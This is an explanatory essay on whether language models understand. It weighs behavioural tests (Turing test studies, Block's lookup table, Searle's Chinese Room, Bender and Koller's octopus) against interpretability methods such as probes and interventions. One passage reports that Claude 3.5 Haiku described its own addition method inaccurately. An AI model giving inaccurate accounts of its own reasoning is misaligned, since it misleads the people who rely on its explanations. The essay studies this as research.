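# Behavioural and mechanistic criteria for saying that a language model understands

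## What is being asked, and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions about law, medicine and arithmetic, often correctly, and many of their users would say that they understand these subjects. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they do. More facts about what the models can do would not always settle the disagreement, because one person may judge understanding by a model's answers and another by what happens inside the model to produce them.

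In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59, and the model answered 95. One way to judge whether it understands what it did is to ask more questions, such as other sums, a word problem or a request to explain. The researchers asked for an explanation, and the model described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The other way is to look at how the network computed the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92 and the other determined that the last digit was 5. Combining them gave 95, so the model's description of its own method was wrong.

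The *behavioural criterion* is the view that what a system says and does, or would say and do, settles whether it understands. Nobody can put every question to a system, so a defender of this view may also count the answers it would have given to questions nobody asked. The *mechanistic criterion* is the view that whether a system understands depends on the internal process that produces its answers. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, make nearly the same distinction between "ability-based" and "model-based" accounts. They also describe two demands that some philosophers add to either account: that the system acquired its abilities through the right sort of contact with the world, and that it has conscious experience.

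Computer scientists mostly judge understanding by behaviour. Porada (2025) justifies this in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* by arguing that nobody can observe meaning directly, but we can study the inferences a reader draws. For example, a reader who does not infer that there is someone called Robert has not understood "Robert woke up". Porada's own tests also showed a weakness in this approach, because language models that did well on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) often failed when the test conditions changed slightly.

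### What understanding is, and what is evidence of it

Chen and colleagues use an example to separate two easily confused questions. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a list of measured times and distances, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION only 76, because the measurements reflect the effect of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time.

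The two scientists agree on all the facts but disagree on the *constitutive question* of what understanding consists in. Dr Benchmark thinks the test score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks understanding is something else, of which the score is an indirect sign, so the score bears only on the *evidential question* of what gives good reason to believe that understanding is present.

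Someone can accept the behavioural criterion and still reject Dr Benchmark's verdict. Asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP returns nothing if its list covers only whole seconds. This further test shows that LOOK-UP relies on a list, without anyone having to open the program. The test works because the list has gaps. It would fail against the complete table that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued that two systems could match in all actual and potential behaviour while only one of them was intelligent.

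Because the questions are separate, people can combine answers to them in ways that the two labels hide. Someone who thinks understanding is internal can still judge it by behaviour, as a law examiner may when using a written paper to find out whether a candidate has legal understanding in their head. Someone who thinks understanding is nothing more than what a system can do may still want to look inside, since any set of tests is finite and the inner workings are a guide to untested cases. An engineer inspects the steel of a bridge for the same reason, although all that matters in the end is whether the bridge carries the load. A researcher's choice to test a model or examine its inner workings therefore does not show whether they accept the mechanistic criterion.

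### Turing's test

The best-known behavioural test comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

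Some commentators read Turing as a behaviourist who thought that thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out, against this reading, that Turing took success in the game to be enough for thinking but allowed that an intelligent machine might do badly, so the game cannot be a definition of thinking. On another reading, which Proudfoot traces to the philosopher James Moor, success is evidence that the machine shares the relevant features of a thinking brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly takes Turing to claim only that if a machine can hold such a conversation, we have good grounds to suppose it intelligent. On this kind of reading, Turing answered the evidential question but not the constitutive one.

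Language models have since played the game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then pick the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona the rate was 36 per cent, and for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 per cent, according to UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one of their participants mistook the model for the person. The studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other.

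The gap between 73 and 36 per cent bears on understanding because the persona instructions told the model what character to play and how to write, but taught it nothing about the subjects an interrogator might raise. Since these instructions doubled the score, the score largely measures the model's manner. Bergen similarly concluded that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

### Grasping connections

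Philosophers who study knowledge usually distinguish understanding from knowing facts. A person can know that the coffee spilled because a friend said so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding the spill means connecting it with other events, such as the knee that jostled the table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find wide agreement that understanding involves making connections. Wittgenstein spoke of "seeing connections", and later writers describe grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Understanding comes in degrees because a person can grasp more or fewer of these links.

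Beyond that, the definitions differ. Some philosophers require that what a person grasps be true; others reply that physicists understand motion with the help of frictionless planes, which do not exist. Some think that understanding requires conscious experience. The meaning of "grasping" is also open to dispute. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, who explains seeing connections as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, grasping is something a system does, which suits the behavioural criterion. If grasping instead means having an inner representation whose parts are related as the subject's parts are, the mechanistic criterion follows. Defining understanding as "grasping connections" therefore does not settle which criterion to use.

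Chen and colleagues add a simple requirement that a claim of understanding specify which system understands and what it understands. Claude 3.5 Haiku alone is a different system from the same model with a calculator, and understanding two-digit addition is narrower than understanding arithmetic.

### Inside a transformer

The language models in the later cases are transformers, a type of neural network. They do a long series of simple calculations on lists of numbers, using many adjustable constants called weights. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training runs the network on existing text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

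The goal of predicting the next token doesn't determine how a model does it. The crudest way is to count. A counting model finishes "The best pet is a" by checking how often "dog" and "cat" followed those words in its training text. On what Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view, large language models do much the same on an enormous scale. Beckmann and Queloz reply that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model meets it, and that we have to examine the model to find out.

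A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*. For each token position, the network keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer cannot erase the list, but it can cancel an earlier addition by adding its negative. Each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, for instance from "Dallas" to the last word of a question about Dallas. *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position separately, using many small units called neurons. The numbers these components compute for a given input are the model's *activations*. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

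A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for a property or thing. An activation with three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in ordinary space, and the direction (1, −1, 0) means raising the first number and lowering the second by the same amount. The further the arrow reaches in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was in the input.

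Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons. They can do so by *superposition*, which means giving features directions that overlap a little. For example, an activation made of two numbers can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Reading along the first direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When all three are present in equal strength, they add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition works as long as few features are active at a time. It makes models harder to study, because a single neuron may take part in many unrelated features, and researchers need special tools to separate them.

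A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure. Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together led to the answer Austin.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers test claims about the inside of a model with two basic methods. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train to read a given piece of information from the activations. Suppose again that an activation x has just three numbers (real ones have far more), and that a researcher wants to know whether it carries the information that the state in question is Texas. She runs the model on many prompts, some about Texan cities and some about others, and records x each time. A program then searches for three weights w and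 a constant b such that

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

comes out positive for the Texan prompts and negative for the rest. Finally she checks the result on prompts that played no part in the search. Say the search ends at w = (1, −1, 0) and b = −1. If the Dallas prompt gives x = (3, −1, 2), the score is 3 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 3, so Texas. If a prompt about Oakland gives (0, 2, −2), the score is 0 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −3, so some other state.

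The probe has shown that someone can read the information out, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have more to do with the probe than with the model. Jin and Harrasse's lecture slides, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, summarize this as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real".

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, the researcher needs an *intervention*, in which she deliberately changes the activations and observes the output. On the Dallas prompt, she subtracts three times w from x, which changes x from (3, −1, 2) to (0, 2, 2) and the probe's score to −3, and then lets the remaining layers run. Two networks could have identical activations up to this point and later layers that compute a single number, answering Austin if it is positive and Sacramento if it is negative. Network A computes 2x₁ − x₂. Network B computes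 x₃, which stores a memorised link between each city and a capital.

| Prompt | x | Probe score | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | (3, −1, 2) | 3 | 7, Austin | 2, Austin |
| Oakland | (0, 2, −2) | −3 | −2, Sacramento | −2, Sacramento |
| Dallas, after the edit | (0, 2, 2) | −3 | −2, Sacramento | 2, Austin |

The two networks give the same answers to all the unedited prompts, and the probe gives the same scores for both. They respond differently to the edit because network A works out its answer from the state, while network B contains information about the state but does not use it.

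Anthropic's researchers ran a real version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, so the edit had not simply broken the model. Claude therefore partly resembles network A on this question, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. Some of their other swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably when the replacement was not an American state, and stronger interventions reveal less about what the model does without them.

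## Block's lookup table: the same answers without intelligence

Networks A and B in the last example gave the same answers but reached them differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that such a hidden difference can decide whether a system is intelligent. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which ordinary people have as much as geniuses do. Something without any thought presumably understands nothing, so his argument also bears on understanding.

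Block wanted to refute the behavioural criterion in its strongest form, so he began by improving Turing's test, which was too easy to refute as it stood.

### Repairing the Turing test

The crudest definition based on the Turing test says that being intelligent just means passing the test whenever someone gives it. Block objected that this makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. His first repair defines intelligence as the *disposition* to pass, which a system has whether or not anybody is testing it. Under this definition, a system can pass by luck without having the disposition, and one that has it can sometimes fail.

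This version still depends on a human judge, but whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judge is. A judge may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one. The program ELIZA worked largely by spotting key words. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so a sentence containing both brought up one of its stock questions about fathers. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a 1991 contest where he was a referee and five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a person.

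Block therefore removed the judge from the test. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion of intelligence, though he doubted it and called the supposition an enormous concession to his opponents. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

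Block's opponents were behaviourists, who define mental states by what people do and are inclined to do. By 1981 philosophers had three well-known objections to this view. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for one they mistake for axle grease. What a desire makes people do depends on what else they believe and want, so behaviour alone cannot define the desire. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who pretend perfectly to be in pain but feel none. The third objection was that a paralysed person can be in pain but unable to wince.

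Block accepted these objections for pain, belief and desire, but he thought that a careful definition of intelligence could escape them. The objections do show that an intelligent being may not act intelligently, since it may be paralysed or prefer to look stupid. His final repair therefore replaces "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition concerns what a system would say in reply to a given remark, whereas a capacity also assumes suitable internal conditions, such as working muscles and a wish to cooperate. The paralysed thinker and the one who plays dumb both keep the capacity. Block called the result the *neo-Turing Test conception*, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

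To show that this capacity is not enough for intelligence, a critic would need an example of an unintelligent system that perfectly pretends to be intelligent. Such a system is hard to imagine, because although people can fake a pain they do not feel, faking intelligent conversation on every topic would seem to require intelligence. The older objections therefore did not refute the neo-Turing Test conception's claim that the capacity is *sufficient* for intelligence.

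### The machine

Block's machine is the example that the older critics lacked, one that imitates intelligent conversation perfectly without being intelligent. Suppose that the test lasts an hour. A typist can press only so many keys in that time, so the number of strings of sentences that could be typed is finite, though enormous. A large and clever team goes through all of them and keeps the ones that read as a conversation in which at least the second party makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team imagines how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. The team records the surviving conversations on tape.

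The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Block also described a version that stores a tree instead of whole conversations. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each message the judge could type next, and so on. If the judge may type only two messages, and each must be either "Do you like tea?" or "Why?", the tree fits into six rows.

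| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| "Do you like tea?" | "Only in the morning." |
| "Why?" | "Why what?" |
| "Do you like tea?" and then "Do you like tea?" | "You've just asked me that." |
| "Do you like tea?" and then "Why?" | "It keeps me awake at night." |
| "Why?" and then "Do you like tea?" | "Yes, but is that what you meant?" |
| "Why?" and then "Why?" | "We're going round in circles." |

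A judge who types "Why?" twice gets "Why what?" and then "We're going round in circles." The machine finds the second reply in the last row of the table, and only the person who wrote that row noticed the repetition. The machine also gives "Why?" three different answers depending on what came before, so it can respond appropriately to context by matching text alone.

The full machine works the same way with a vastly longer table, which has an entry for everything a judge could type, including gibberish. In Block's later chapter the aunt is named Bubbles. When the judge tells her to explain general relativity, she refers him to her nephew, the professor, and when he types a row of x's and y's, she replies that her nephew warned her about weird messages. Commenting on a web forum as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that the programmers cover every idea a judge might have by answering every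 sequence of letters and spaces that fits into the time. They do not have to foresee a clever idea such as a laser, because one of the sequences will describe it and they write a reply when they get to it.

So the machine has the capacity that counts as intelligence under the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Other philosophers later nicknamed it Blockhead.

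The argument extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Such eyes would be no reason to deny them intelligence. Only finitely many of these pictures exist at a given resolution, so only finitely many sequences fit into an hour. Programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each sequence, and a robot could then behave as sensibly as a person in every situation by looking up its actions in that list.

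### Psychologism and the Martians

Block concluded that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He called the second claim *psychologism*, which is the mechanistic criterion applied to intelligence. He admitted that his argument had a small gap. He had defined psychologism in terms of two systems with exactly the same behaviour, but the machine talks sensibly and need not talk exactly as any real person would. To close the gap, he imagined the programmers using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say in reply to anything.

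Many philosophers resisted psychologism because they thought it made human minds the standard for all minds. The philosopher Michael Dummett had written that if a Martian or a robot learned to speak a human language, we should credit it with knowing the language as readily as we credit a person, however different its insides. Block agreed about the Martians. He imagined that we had traded with them for years, contributed to their journals and enjoyed their films, and that psychologists then found that their minds work differently from ours. One species might, for instance, draw inferences directly from sentences of its own language, while the other first translated them into a logical notation that makes inference simpler. Calling the Martians unintelligent for that reason would be crude chauvinism. Psychologism does not require this, because it rules out only some kinds of processing, such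 as the machine's, and many different kinds may still produce intelligent behaviour.

Because the argument is this modest, it is of limited use for judging a language model. It rules out the lookup table and allows that Martians who process information differently from us could be intelligent, but it does not say which kinds of processing in between are good enough. It also does not discredit behaviour as evidence. Block accepted that we normally find out whether something is intelligent by looking at what it can say and do. His argument answers the constitutive question of whether intelligent behaviour is enough to make something intelligent, and it should make us doubt behavioural evidence only where we have some reason to suspect a lookup table.

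### Objections and replies

Nobody could build the machine, since it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. In the later chapter he compared unintelligent machines that pass the test with married bachelors. If "intelligent" meant passing the test, neither could exist, even in a universe with quite different physics. Someone might call the neo-Turing Test conception a law of psychology rather than a definition. Block answered that laws of physics rule out the machine, by limiting how much information fits into a given space. If those laws were different, the machine could exist alongside people whose psychology was exactly like ours.

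Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978. To deal with the size of the table, he proposed that a system should count as intelligent only if it produced its sensible replies without an explosion in the amount of searching it had to do. Block thought this conceded his point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the system. He also argued that the condition is hard to state correctly, since requiring a system only to put off the explosion for long enough might let in some cut-down version of the machine, while requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude human beings.

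Block added a second counterexample, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It solves the same equations over and over, with no explosive search, and Block thought it was arguably unintelligent. This example is much less persuasive, because the simulation tracks everything that happens in a person between question and answer, whereas the table leaves all of it out. Block admitted that he had little space to argue the case.

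Another objection is that the machine is intelligent in its own odd way, and that Block merely reserves the word for systems like us. Block replied with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the other game, so that they are unknowingly playing each other. Once we learn this, we stop admiring Jones, and Block concluded that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows impressive performances to mislead. The story proves less than he needed, because Jones would be exposed as soon as he faced a single grandmaster. He lacks even the capacity to play well, while the machine has the capacity to talk well for an hour. Block's case therefore rests on the judgement that looking things up in a list is too poor a process to be thinking. He said that it lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and he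 wished he could say more about what that richness is. He compared himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by pointing out that it makes paper clips alive, which one can do without a definition of one's own. A behaviourist can look at the table and still call it intelligent without contradicting himself, but most people find that as hard to believe as the claim that paper clips are alive.

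Block credited the lookup machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, but he denied that the same is true of every machine we build. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents contributed to it. When the lookup machine makes a pun, by contrast, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as an answer to that conversation. Block judged the machine unintelligent even without programmers. In a footnote, he considered an identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident and judged it just as unintelligent, because its processing is just as elementary. This matters for language models because no team of programmers filled them with answers. If Block is right, what counts is how a system uses what it has stored, regardless of where that material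 came from.

Any particular machine would fail a long enough test, because its tape runs out. Block pointed out that people have limits too, and few could get through a test lasting ninety years. A critic can answer that people stop because of death, boredom or a full memory, while their grasp of language, unlike the tape, has no built-in limit. Block agreed, but argued that this answer separates a person's language mechanisms from memory and motivation, and a behaviourist may not appeal to such inner parts. His reply succeeds against a strict behaviourist, and against anyone else who wants to keep the contrast between people and tables without looking inside either.

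Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He therefore took the example to support a version of behaviourism. He sided with Wittgenstein, for whom there might be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned. To defend this view, a behaviourist has to identify something in the machine's behaviour that shows it is unintelligent. One candidate is its ignorance of recent events, but Block had already observed that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can be intelligent. A better candidate is that the machine cannot continue when its tape ends after an hour, whereas a person could. The behaviourist then has to hold that the machine's replies during the hour were unintelligent because of what would have happened afterwards. Block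 also imagined programmers who keep adding tape ahead of the conversation without ever seeing the questions. If that is possible, the machine could continue after the hour too, and this difference would disappear.

### How far a language model resembles the machine

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained on a sizeable part of the internet and could converse about almost anything. Millière and Buckner (2024) wrote in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that to philosophers it could look like a thought experiment come to life, and they took seriously the possibility that it worked by retrieval. Neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, where there is no rule to learn. A model whose training text contained a test may show no more intelligence by passing it than a student who copies the answer key. In the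 second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner reported evidence that this had happened with Codeforces, a programming contest, where GPT-4 did much worse on problems that were not in its training data.

Unlike Block's machine, a language model constantly receives questions that nobody prepared answers for. If it only retrieved stored text, new questions could reveal this, as they did with the LOOK-UP program for falling objects.

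This is why Millière and Buckner proposed treating the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a dull explanation that researchers should try to refute before accepting a more interesting one. Students of animal behaviour similarly try to rule out a reflex before crediting an animal with insight. In one experiment they discussed, researchers showed GPT-4 the program for a text-based game about an everyday task and asked it to write another about a new task. The new program ran in 28 per cent of cases, and in 57 per cent when GPT-4 could see the error messages and try again. A program that runs need not be a good game, and Millière and Buckner called the result very tentative evidence that the model represents how objects in the game interact. They concluded that language models are more than Blockheads because they blend patterns from their training data into new outputs,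 but that showing how they do this requires studying their internal mechanisms.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a more targeted test that Patel and Pavlick ran with colours in 2022. They gave a GPT model sixty examples from one part of the spectrum, each pairing a numerical colour code with a name, such as [255, 165, 0] with orange. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers had randomly shuffled the pairs.

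The model might have seen the real pairs during training, so the researchers also tested it after rotating the whole colour space. Every code now went with a different name, but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another. The model scored 36 per cent. It can't have remembered pairs that the researchers had just made up, so it most likely used the relations between colours. Scores of this size still mean many wrong answers, although the marking was strict and did not accept "wine" for "dark red".

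Defenders of the lookup view have replied that a model may retrieve answers approximately. Yetman illustrates this with an English–French translator that sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it answers *chaton* because the pairs ki, it and tt also occur in "kitten". A table of this kind does generalise. Yetman replies that its categories are themselves representations of the input, so it is an example of what he was defending. This seems right, but a system can have representations that are too poor for anyone to credit it with understanding. With only those two words stored, the same translator would also turn "kitchen" into *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares ki, it and en with "kitten". Yetman took no position on whether language models understand.

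Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, applied Block's lesson to the best-known behavioural study of GPT-4. Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave the model a wide variety of tasks, many drawing on psychologists' ideas about intelligence. They reported "sparks" of general intelligence and thought that one conversation about mathematics reflected profound understanding despite a mistake. Grzankowski called their method black-box interpretability because it looks only at inputs and outputs.

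Grzankowski's first complaint was that tests suitable for children need not be suitable for a language model. When a child passes a test that adults pass by thinking, we infer that the child is thinking too, partly because we know from evolutionary biology and brain studies that children work much as adults do. We have similar but weaker evidence about a crow that bends a piece of straw to fish food out of a bottle. We have no such evidence about GPT-4, which was also trained on far more text than any child reads. Grzankowski did not object to its being made of silicon, and he allowed that it might have an alien kind of intelligence, but he argued that passing a test designed for people does not show this by itself.

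He also argued that intelligent-looking behaviour can come from mimicry, as with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. Investigators questioned Hans with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew, and they worked out that he was reacting to people's unintentional cues. They did this without examining his brain, so the case supports careful behavioural testing more than it supports looking inside. Block's machine would be harder to expose, because it would pass every variation its programmers had covered. GPT-4 lies between the two. Researchers can expose its failures with new questions, as they did with the programming problems, but they cannot know how many kinds of shortcut they have failed to think of.

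Grzankowski's remedy was what he called inner interpretability, the study of a model's weights and activations to find out what it represents and which procedures it carries out. He thought language models had made progress on flexible learning and sensitivity to meaning, which older examples of unintelligent machines lack. In his view, the activity inside the models, and not merely their conversations, gave grounds for speaking of real sparks of intelligence rather than mimicry. His advice was hard to follow for GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released the model's weights. Millière and Buckner noted that outside researchers therefore could not analyse its activations in detail and could only test its answers.

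## The Chinese Room and the octopus: the view that no program is enough

Block ruled out lookup tables but left open which other kinds of program could amount to intelligence. A year earlier, John Searle had argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could amount to understanding. On his view, neither a computer's good answers nor a good method of computing them shows that it understands.

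### The room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands and that the program also explains how people understand. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers will say that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

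Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and they identify the characters only by shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and whatever he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

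1. A person could run any program by following its rules, without understanding what its symbols are about.
2. If running a program were enough for understanding, that person would understand.
3. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

The first premise relies on programs being formal, meaning that their rules identify symbols by shape, so a person can follow the rules without knowing what the symbols stand for. Searle summed this up by saying that computers have syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

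Replacing Block's table with a program that reasons answers his objection but not Searle's, because the rules in the room can be as sophisticated as anyone likes. They could include procedures for drawing inferences or keeping track of who is in the restaurant and what they have eaten. Searle explicitly denied that his point was that two machines can give the same answers by different principles.

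### Does the whole room understand?

The best-known objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still understand no Chinese, and Searle concluded that nothing in him would either.

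That last step is not valid in general, since a person's immune system can tell one virus from another when the person can't. Searle foresaw that his opponents might describe two subsystems in one head, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his opponents deny that the Chinese one knows only this, so he cannot use that claim to refute them. He also argued that they had no independent reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese. They could point only to the good answers and the program, and the example was meant to show that these are not enough. If they were, he added, we might have to say that the stomach understands, since we can also describe it as processing information. The example shows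 that the man does not understand Chinese, but it does not settle whether the system does.

Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thought they were conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough, since they had added causal contact with the world. He also thought the robot would not help, because if he sat inside it, the camera would only send him more symbols, and he would not know that some of the symbols he handed out moved the robot's arms.

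A third group of critics proposed a program that imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined the man operating a network of water pipes instead of following rules for characters. Each connection in the network corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons), and the man opens and closes valves until Chinese answers come out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand these answers. Researchers are unlikely to find a program that matches a brain more closely, so if Searle is right about the pipes, no discovery about a language model's computations could show that it understands.

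Searle did think machines could understand, because he regarded brains as machines. He thought something about their physical make-up produces understanding, and that Martians made of different stuff might understand too. He therefore agreed that what happens inside matters, but he meant physical causes, which he never identified. He argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a computer that simulates long division does divide. His opponents think understanding is more like division than like rain, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

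### The octopus

Bender and Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper appeared in July 2020, when the leading models included BERT and GPT-2. They defined *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker can use e to get across. To understand is to work out i from e. They defined a language model as a system trained only on form, and concluded that it cannot learn this relation, however much text it receives.

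They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can't build one, so it sends back something B often said: "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply.

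Searle's room never gives a bad answer, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's answers would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Researchers can therefore test this prediction, and part of it has failed. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that by 2023 researchers had taught small transformers to add.

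Guerzhoy also traces the mistake to Bender and Koller's assumption that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep saying new things. In effect, it would have to build Block's table. A learner that prefers simple explanations can instead find the rule that produced the data. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could only watch the sky and still arrived at good theories of how the planets move.

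GPT-2 also failed the bear test. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. Today's chatbots give much more sensible advice, but this does not refute Bender and Koller, who exempted systems that learn from more than form. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, likewise noted that Bender and Koller's argument supports no strong prediction about such systems. Using the octopus to show that a present-day chatbot understands nothing therefore extends the argument beyond the systems it covers.

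Bender and Koller also said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, but this is less clear than it seems. Suppose it has learned from the messages how similarly A and B use their words, and places "coconut" and "mango" 2 units apart, "mango" and "rope" 4, and "coconut" and "rope" 5. Three unfamiliar objects then sink to the sea floor. Judging by their look and feel, the octopus places the first and third 2 units apart, the second and third 4, and the first and second 5. The two sets of distances match only if the first object is the coconut, the second the rope and the third the mango.

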